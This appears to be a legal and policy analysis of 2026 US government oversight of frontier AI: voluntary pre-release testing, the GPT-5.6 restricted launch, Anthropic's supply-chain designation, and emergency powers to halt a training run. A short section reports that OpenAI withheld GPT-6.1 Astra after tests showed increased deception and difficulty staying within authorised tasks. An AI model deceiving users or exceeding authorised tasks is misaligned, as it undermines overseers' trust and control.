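President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes testing voluntary. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped that draft in May.

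Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
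- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered on that ground alone. Unlike the EU's computing threshold, the benchmark also does not let developers calculate in advance whether a model is covered. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues that the government could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves secret. Export-control rules long did something similar by listing the encryption key lengths they covered.

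Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although many press reports describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also does not say what happens if the government finds a problem or wants more time.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence requirement, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. The export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later therefore did not breach the order, although it fitted badly with the order's voluntary approach. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable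 in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials made the voluntary process compulsory in practice.

### The framework that the White House kept private

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, yet the administration would not say what the framework contained. The official explained that the government need not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

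Accounts differ on who had read it by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that they submitted edits in late July. But Semafor reported on 4 August that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen any details. These reports could all be right if the three companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

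Later that day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final, since attendees discussed a possible further event. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

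Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people familiar with the briefing. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but one of these people said it defined neither condition clearly. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, so the review would come too late to affect a training run. A mixed group of officials would carry out the review. No single department or official is in charge, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

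The framework may also affect internal deployment. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Developers that follow this rule would lose some of the benefit of a new model, including its help with their own research, for up to a month. But a company can avoid the restriction by not submitting the model.

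Open-weight models are exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is a serious gap, because a check before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to volunteer for a review involving the NSA. American developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Nolan reports that it could spare them obstacles while they catch up, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

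By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the White House's framework for testing AI models to be published. The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to bodies such as the UK's AISI, which tests some of the same models.

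### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cited security concerns and was still building its testing framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the company would comply because this was the best way to get to a wide release quickly, according to The Information.

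Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That may be wrong, because an official had said earlier that the administration asked Anthropic to delay Fable 5 and that Anthropic declined. If the official was right, OpenAI was the first company to agree publicly to such a request, and it did so after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

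The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The public statement could mean that OpenAI only notified the government, whereas the memo describes a veto over each customer. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with staff.

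OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, Fortune (2026) reported. But the company criticized it, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman told CNBC that the company had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the preceding weeks (Fortune, 2026). Neither the government nor OpenAI published a standard for the model to meet. As De Mooy points out, nobody outside the talks could tell when the review period had started, what would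 justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI stopped itself

In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of its own tests. The company had planned to release it in October, but it fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, which described increased deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. There is no public sign that the government asked OpenAI to withhold the model.

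The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, but OpenAI's own decision had a larger effect, stopping the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The federal process might not have caught the problem with Astra, because the order's benchmark measures hacking skill and not whether a model deceives its users. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the result and could have changed its mind at any time. A competitor with the same test results would have been free to release its model.

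### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps add up to one because the June shutdown showed every developer what might happen if it refused. The think tank also fears that an administration could abuse this power politically, by secretly giving one party's organisation early access before an election or by holding up a model while a favoured competitor released its own.

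Some critics on the right agree about the effect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that it was a system of soft compliance. In Ji's view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national-security risk.

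The White House says that it approves nothing, and section 3(c) of the order formally supports that claim. Early access also does not have to delay a release. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and mentions no restriction on the launch.

Comparison with the FDA's approval of new drugs helps to separate the legal question from the practical one.

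| | FDA approval of a new drug | Federal review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Release without approval | A criminal offence | Lawful |
| Standard | Set by statute | Classified or unpublished |
| Time | Usually six to ten months | Up to 30 days of government access, with no published rule for what follows |
| Appeal | To a federal court, once a refusal is final | None, because there is no formal decision |
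| Coverage | Every new drug | Closed models whose developers take part |

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI did not launch it widely until officials agreed. It describes the whole system less well, since only one company is known to have waited for such agreement. Unlike real licensing, the review also gives developers no published criteria to meet and no right of appeal, and it gives the public no assurance that every dangerous model will be reviewed.

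The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier defended voluntary testing a month before the order. They argued that the President probably had no authority to make vetting compulsory. They concluded that the Defense Production Act, a statute on economic emergencies and the Communications Act of 1934 would each need a strained reading to cover compulsory vetting. They proposed that laboratories voluntarily let CAISI test new models for two or three weeks before general release.

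Under this proposal, a bad result would not stop a release. CAISI would warn CISA, whose director would consider whether a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their security weaknesses. The government would not need a veto because the testing period would give defenders a head start on attackers. Companies would have reasons to take part, since an attack using a model that had not been through testing would damage the developer's reputation and might lead Congress to pass stricter rules.

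Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls, which the government used against Anthropic five weeks later. Their legal conclusion still holds for a general vetting requirement, because an export-control letter does not oblige any company to submit a model for testing. But the letter weakens their account of testing as a free choice, because a laboratory that declines now has to consider the risk of export controls as well as its reputation.

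De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle but wants a fixed limit on how long they can last. After that, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This rule would keep the process voluntary, and if the government did invoke a power, a court would have its stated reasons to review.

### If a company refused

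OpenAI would have broken no known law if it had ignored the request and opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it cannot create duties or penalties for private companies unless a statute gives the President that power. The two White House offices that made the request advise the President and coordinate policy, and they cannot fine a developer or shut down its service. CAISI could have complained that OpenAI was a poor partner, but it could not have stopped the launch.

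The government would have needed another power to stop the model. The quickest option was another export-control letter with immediate effect, like the one it had just used. The legal basis would have been just as weak for foreign customers who only use a model remotely, and the letter could not have barred Americans from using the model. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as another possible way to compel the company. Agencies could also have stopped buying from OpenAI, which would have cost the company money but left the model available.

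A company that agrees to an informal government request to delay a release has little to challenge in court. Federal courts normally review only an agency's final decisions, and a phone call asking for a delay is unlikely to count as one. The company's best argument would be that officials had used threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect of the notices and ruled that they were unconstitutional censorship. An AI company would have to prove a similar threat and persuade the court that releasing a model is speech, which is not settled.

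Even a strong lawsuit would probably take longer than the delay it challenged. OpenAI launched publicly in 13 days by cooperating, whereas Anthropic's public model was unavailable for more than two weeks after the company declined to withdraw it. A developer that expects a similar choice will usually lose less by waiting, at least while the requested delays last weeks rather than months.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

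On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw would therefore report it to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which implies that they are not law now.

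On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

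The task force has not changed who can block a model. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules. They commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The President also cannot give a task force power over private companies if no statute has given him that power.

It may change how much the government knows, because Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", but Stan reports no penalty for either. Companies still have reason to take the statement seriously, because Michael is also the Pentagon official who said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to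 keep AI laboratories in line.

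## US emergency and defence powers

Congress has given the President broad powers over private industry for wars and emergencies, but it wrote none of them with AI models in mind. In a hypothetical case, intelligence officials warn the President on 7 December 2026 that a model that an American company, Calder AI, is training will probably be able to design a dangerous virus. The President wants the run stopped within a week, but Calder has refused to pause it. The company trains on 100,000 of its own chips in Ohio, employs only Americans and has no foreign customers, so an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received would not help. A foreign investment fund owns 4% of Calder's shares.

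### Priority orders and chip allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President require a company to accept contracts and perform them ahead of all its other work (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The President does not have to declare an emergency first. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a warning about an engineered virus would probably qualify.

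Federal agencies routinely use the priority power by putting a rating on contracts that must be filled first. They do this to get more of something or to get it sooner, as the government did with masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. To stop Calder's run with a rated contract, an agency would have to buy so much computing from the company that no chips were left for training. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting all 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million.

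Even then the plan might fail. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company has to rearrange its other work only if it cannot otherwise deliver the rated order on time, so Calder could rent computing elsewhere for the government and keep training on its own chips. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may also reject a rated order for "a service not performed", so Calder could refuse the order if it sells access to finished models and not raw computing.

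The allocation power comes closer to what the President wants. Under the same regulations, a "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of something, or to divert its facilities to another purpose. Read alone, that provision would cover an order to Calder to stop using its chips for training. But the regulations allow allocation only when priority contracts cannot solve a shortage, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy.

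The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition on Title I of the Defense Production Act generally. The President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statutory text attaches this condition only to controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order about one company's chips might not need the finding.

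A President would have a respectable legal basis for an allocation order diverting Calder's chips if the government needed the computing and could not get enough elsewhere. Advanced chips are scarce, and the government has real uses for them, such as searching the software of power grids and hospitals for weaknesses. The training run would stop as a side effect. In 2024, LawAI suggested a more ambitious version, in which the government would allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. That would work better on chips a manufacturer had not yet delivered than on chips already running in Ohio.

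The US government has stopped lawful businesses before in order to redirect their resources. In 1942 the War Production Board closed non-essential gold mines so that miners and equipment would go to more useful metals. It acted under an earlier statute worded much like the Defense Production Act (DPA), and the Supreme Court later refused the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Korean War the government rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the DPA to hold back exports of masks and gloves so that American hospitals could use them, although LawAI writes that nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War.

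In all three cases officials wanted the metal, the workers or the masks for something else. In Calder's case the government has no use for the chips and only wants to keep the model from existing. Critics of President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction. LawAI considered that argument dubious, and it was dubious as an objection to a duty to file reports. But it is the strongest objection to an order to stop a training run, because the order would produce nothing. Congress once gave the President a more suitable power, to requisition property, but let it lapse after the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

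The penalties are also weak. A wilful breach of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for Calder, though its executives might well worry about prison. The government could also ask a federal court for an injunction, and defying one would cost Calder far more than the fine. But the judge would first have to consider whether the government's order was lawful.

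### Money, information and voluntary agreements

Title III of the DPA lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy their products. The President must first determine that the support is essential to national defence, and under the main section, support above $50 million for any one shortfall needs an act of Congress. President Trump invoked Title III in April 2026 for several kinds of energy project. By October, some of the money was going to a natural-gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The government could offer Calder a subsidy to pause the run, but Calder could refuse it.

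Section 705 of Title VII lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and its last survey of the AI sector before the Biden administration was in 1994. President Biden appears to have relied on it for the reporting duties that Executive Order 14110 placed on AI developers. LawAI thought those duties lawful but unusual, because companies had to keep reporting indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys were one-time requests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no comparable duty has replaced it. A new demand could require Calder to disclose its test results and how far the run had progressed. That information would give the President better evidence for some other order, but the demand could not itself halt the run.

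Section 708, also in Title VII, could help if Calder refused to pause only because its competitors would carry on. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Without that defence, a court might treat a joint pause as a cartel. LawAI mentions agreements to pause training runs or to set a pace for their growth. A company that declined to join could still train.

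### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government's best-known attempt to use Title I against an AI developer aimed to widen the Pentagon's use of the company's model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

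Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. The government could have asked for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. It would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, and the DPA's language about allocating services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary gave that argument some support. Anthropic would have answered that the restrictions were part of the service it sold. Alternatively, the government could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits. This looks more like ordering a new product, which the DPA does not clearly allow, although some agencies have claimed it does.

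A President who wanted to use Title I against Calder would face a similar difficulty. Title I applies most clearly when the government wants to be first in line for a company's existing product. It applies less clearly to an order to retrain a model, and less clearly still to an order to make no product at all.

Hegseth's deadline passed without any public order under the DPA. The Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which seems inconsistent with the claim that its technology was too important for the military to do without.

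### An Act that expires on 11 December

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for months at a time. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap spending law that followed extended it to 11 December (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). The President signed the stopgap law on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

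The legal basis for an order to Calder on 7 December would therefore lapse four days later unless Congress acted. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that by 3 December Senate leaders were preparing a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill. A further extension is likely, since the last one passed both chambers easily. Section 708, on voluntary agreements, is permanent, so it needs no extension.

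The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 but let the President use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would add a step in Calder's case but would not be a great obstacle, since the President can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

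### IEEPA and the need for a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is much better suited than the DPA to ordering a halt. Once the President declares a national emergency, the Act allows the government to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions and dealings in property. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Presidents have used IEEPA mainly for sanctions. By LawAI's count, it was the sole or primary basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act.

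However, IEEPA applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and only to property or transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President could say that the emergency lay in foreign terrorists or intelligence services who might obtain Calder's model. But the intelligence warning concerned what the model could do, and an American might misuse it just as easily.

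The foreign fund's shares would be the government's best evidence of a foreign interest. The Treasury interprets "interest" very broadly, and courts have often agreed. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order freezing an American charity's assets because of its links with the Palestinian armed group Hamas. A small, passive shareholding by a fund with no part in the danger is a much weaker link. Shareholders do not ordinarily own a company's chips or data, and Calder could try to remove the foreign interest by buying back the shares.

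IEEPA also does not authorize the president to regulate personal communications or the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on these exceptions when they blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exceptions cover model weights sent abroad. They would be a more serious obstacle to an order against publishing a model than to an order against a domestic training run, which neither imports nor exports anything.

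In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the statute's express power to prohibit foreign transactions, so ordinary sanctions remain lawful. But it makes broad readings of the statute riskier, because the majority refused to find a major power in general words like "regulate". An order halting a domestic training run because of a 4% foreign shareholding would need a similarly broad reading of "interest".

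### Old powers over radio and nuclear secrets

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the President to close or take over communications equipment. Under paragraph (c), after proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President can close radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a set range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added these words in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers might follow radio signals to American cities.

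Computer chips emit some radiation within the range, so LawAI says the definition could arguably cover most of the servers and data centres used for AI. But people do not use a server's stray emissions to navigate, and a court would probably give weight to what Congress was trying to prevent. No government has used paragraph (c) on computers. LawAI writes that no government has ever used it, but President Franklin Roosevelt invoked section 606 in December 1941 to control and close radio stations.

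Paragraph (d) covers facilities for "wire communication", which might include the cables and routers that connect Calder's data centre to outside networks. The paragraph applies only during a war or the threat of one. Cutting the connection would not necessarily stop a computation inside the building. Under either paragraph, the government would owe the owner just compensation.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls "Restricted Data", which includes information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, even if a private person produced it without access to government secrets. The Act forbids disclosing such data with intent to harm the United States or reason to believe it will do so, and lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. In 1979 the government used this power to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The ban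 lasted about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. LawAI rates use of the Act against AI as "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation. A judge might restrict the release of a model that had learned to design a nuclear weapon, but the government would find it harder to stop a training run only because the model might learn this. The Act does not apply to viruses.

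### How a court would read the order

Calder would sue, and the outcome would depend largely on how far the judge deferred to the government. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that "allocate" includes switching off a training run, the court would consider the argument but would not have to accept it just because it was reasonable.

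*Loper Bright* does not remove discretion that Congress has expressly granted. The DPA lets the President do what the President "shall deem necessary or appropriate", so a court would be reluctant to second-guess whether national defence required an action. But the court could still decide whether the action counted as an allocation. That question matters more in Calder's case, and the government's position on it is weaker.

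The major questions doctrine makes the government's task harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to adopt it. Judges look especially for a new and sweeping power claimed under an old statute. The government could argue that stopping one run at one company is a small matter. Calder would reply that the same reading lets a President halt any training run in the country, a power no President has claimed since Congress passed the DPA in 1950.

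The government can answer a major questions objection better under the Defense Production Act (DPA) than under most statutes because, as Rozenshtein observes, Congress plainly authorised the President to direct parts of the economy under it. Justices also disagree on whether the doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, has argued that it should not. Only three of the six justices in that case's majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. But the three who relied on it applied it to an emergency statute, which suggests that declaring an emergency would not protect the order against Calder from the doctrine.

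In past emergencies, courts have deferred more on the facts than on the extent of the President's powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, although the government said a strike would endanger troops. In 2021 the Court ended a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic because the public-health statute cited for the ban did not authorize it. The Court was more generous in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), upholding orders on Iranian assets. The property in that case was foreign, and the orders helped to free American hostages. A judge in Calder's case would probably accept the intelligence warning about the virus and then ask which statute allows the President to stop a domestic computation.

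The first week is different because the judge would not yet be deciding the final question. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to obey under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. The judge would weigh the harm to each side as well as the law. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving Calder's chips idle for seven days would cost about $34 million, and the company could resume from its saved weights afterwards. Given a credible warning of an epidemic, a judge might accept that loss and leave a doubtful order in place briefly. Keeping it there for months would require a much better legal argument.

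### LawAI's 2024 ranking and what followed

In a 2024 memo, LawAI estimated how likely the government was to use each existing power to oversee AI. The table compares these estimates for the main federal powers with events since then.

| Power | LawAI's estimate in 2024 | Events since |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I (priorities and allocation) | Reasonably likely | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 but issued no public order |
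| DPA Title III (incentives) | Reasonably likely | The Trump administration used it for minerals and energy |
| DPA Title VII (information) | In use, with further use reasonably likely | President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025 |
| Export controls | In use, with further use likely | A letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down two models |
| IEEPA | In use, with further use possible | The Supreme Court rejected the tariffs in February 2026 |
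| Conditions on federal money | Reasonably likely | The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms and excluded Anthropic |
| Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation | No known use against a model |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Unlikely | No known use against a model |

The estimates held up fairly well, especially for export controls and purchasing. But they cover only the chance that officials would use a power in some way, and LawAI declined to predict whether any use would survive in court. The memo's table rates use of Title I as reasonably likely, but that could mean only giving the government first access to cloud computing. LawAI thought aggressive use against dangerous training was unlikely.

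Legal opinion since then has not become more favourable to an order like the one against Calder. Ball and Frazier doubted in May 2026 that these statutes allowed even compulsory testing, and halting a run is a greater intrusion than testing a finished model. Rozenshtein sees a stronger case for the government under the DPA, but was considering demands for access to Claude, which are closer to the Act's purpose.

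The February dispute also showed that a threat can matter even if its legal basis is weak. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The company did not give in, and the Pentagon turned to its power as a customer.

### Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these actions. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

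A supply-chain risk normally means that someone could tamper with equipment or software before or after the government buys it, for instance by adding a hidden way in for spies. The administration applied the label to Anthropic, which had openly refused to drop two restrictions. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
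|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Technology for the Defense Department's national-security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The court left it in force on 8 April |
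| Later ruling | Lin ruled for Anthropic in August | The court upheld it on 25 September |

Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, which lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A company challenging a designation under section 3252 can instead go to an ordinary trial court. This is why two courts ruled on much the same conduct without either overruling the other.

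The D.C. Circuit's April decision concerned only whether to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk, and found that the balance favoured the government. They also agreed to decide the case quickly. The ruling is little guide to how a court would treat Calder, because the government has far more freedom to choose what it buys than to stop a company from making something.

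At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first and could have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in early June, as Miller reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

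In August, Lin found that the designation under section 3252 was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about the safe use of its models. Lin called the official record justifying the government's actions "slim". A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Section 4713's broader wording probably helped the government, because the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

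The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic under section 4713 despite losing in San Francisco. The majority's reasoning could matter to other developers, because every company that hosts and updates a model can influence that model.

The exclusion has narrower effects than Hegseth first announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department conceded in the San Francisco case that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for commercial work or for other federal agencies. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon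 separately told it not to.

A designation can still hurt a company. Anthropic loses defence sales, and contractors that do not want to track which uses are allowed may drop Claude altogether. Other customers may take an official security warning seriously even if it concerns a contract dispute. But neither procurement statute makes it unlawful to train a model or sell it to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the section 4713 designation was in force, and only the export-control order got them switched off.

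A designation would give the President even less control over Calder's run. The company has no defence contract to lose, and a half-trained model that no agency has bought poses no obvious risk to the government's supply chain. If Calder hoped to sell to the Pentagon later, it might pause to avoid being excluded, but it could lawfully keep training.

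## Legal power over a training run: chips, remote computing and data centres

The US government now holds the strongest power over frontier training, and that power falls mainly on Chinese developers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which depend on American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse to let a Chinese company have them. An American developer that already owns its chips does not need permission to use them. The EU AI Act exempts development before a model goes on the market, so it does not require permission for training either.

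### The licence requirement for chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control AI chips in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A company needs a licence to send a chip to China, whether from the United States or another country, if its performance exceeds set limits. The requirement also covers chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips if their production relies on certain American technology. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them.

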